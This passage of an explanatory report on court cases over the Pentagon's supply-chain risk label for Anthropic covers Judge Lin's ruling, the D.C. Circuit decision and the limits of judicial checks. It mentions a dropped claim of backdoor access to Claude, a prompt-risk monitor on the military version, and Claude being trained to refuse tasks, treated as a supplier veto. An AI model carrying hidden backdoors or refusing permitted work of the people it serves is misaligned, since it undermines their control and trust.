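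Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Officials had argued that Anthropic might have backdoor access to Claude on military systems, but they largely dropped this claim once it was clear that the company had none. Lin also ruled that the government should have let Anthropic respond first, and that the label did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it as a potential saboteur.

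Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington, D.C., over a label that Hegseth had imposed under a different law. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). On 25 September the appeals court ruled 2–1 that manipulation does not require a bad motive and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law in her case, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the ground that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's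 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but Anthropic's other federal customers can keep it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

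The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto is reasonable, because it would leave an army unsure when it could use the product. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin had given this uncertainty too little weight. But the Pentagon could have solved the problem by changing suppliers, which Lin's preliminary order of 26 March (Lin 2026) explicitly left it free to do. It did not need to forbid contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic.

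The courts were a partial check. Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month and struck them down after six months. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the supply chain risk label it was reviewing. It described the harm as financial and limited to one company, and did not want judges managing the army's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. A government that blacklisted a developer for reporting a fault in wartime might get the same deference. Even a developer that expected to win in court might stay quiet, since few could afford months without government customers.

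Lin's order confirms that Anthropic can't directly see how the military uses Claude. The military version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores. Nobody has shown, however, that the Pentagon hid a misaligned model.

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon because it was a separate company with its own lawyers, other customers and a right to free speech. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, Amodei would have been a government official objecting to an order. Hegseth could have replaced him without labeling anyone a supply-chain risk, and Lin might never have seen the memo.
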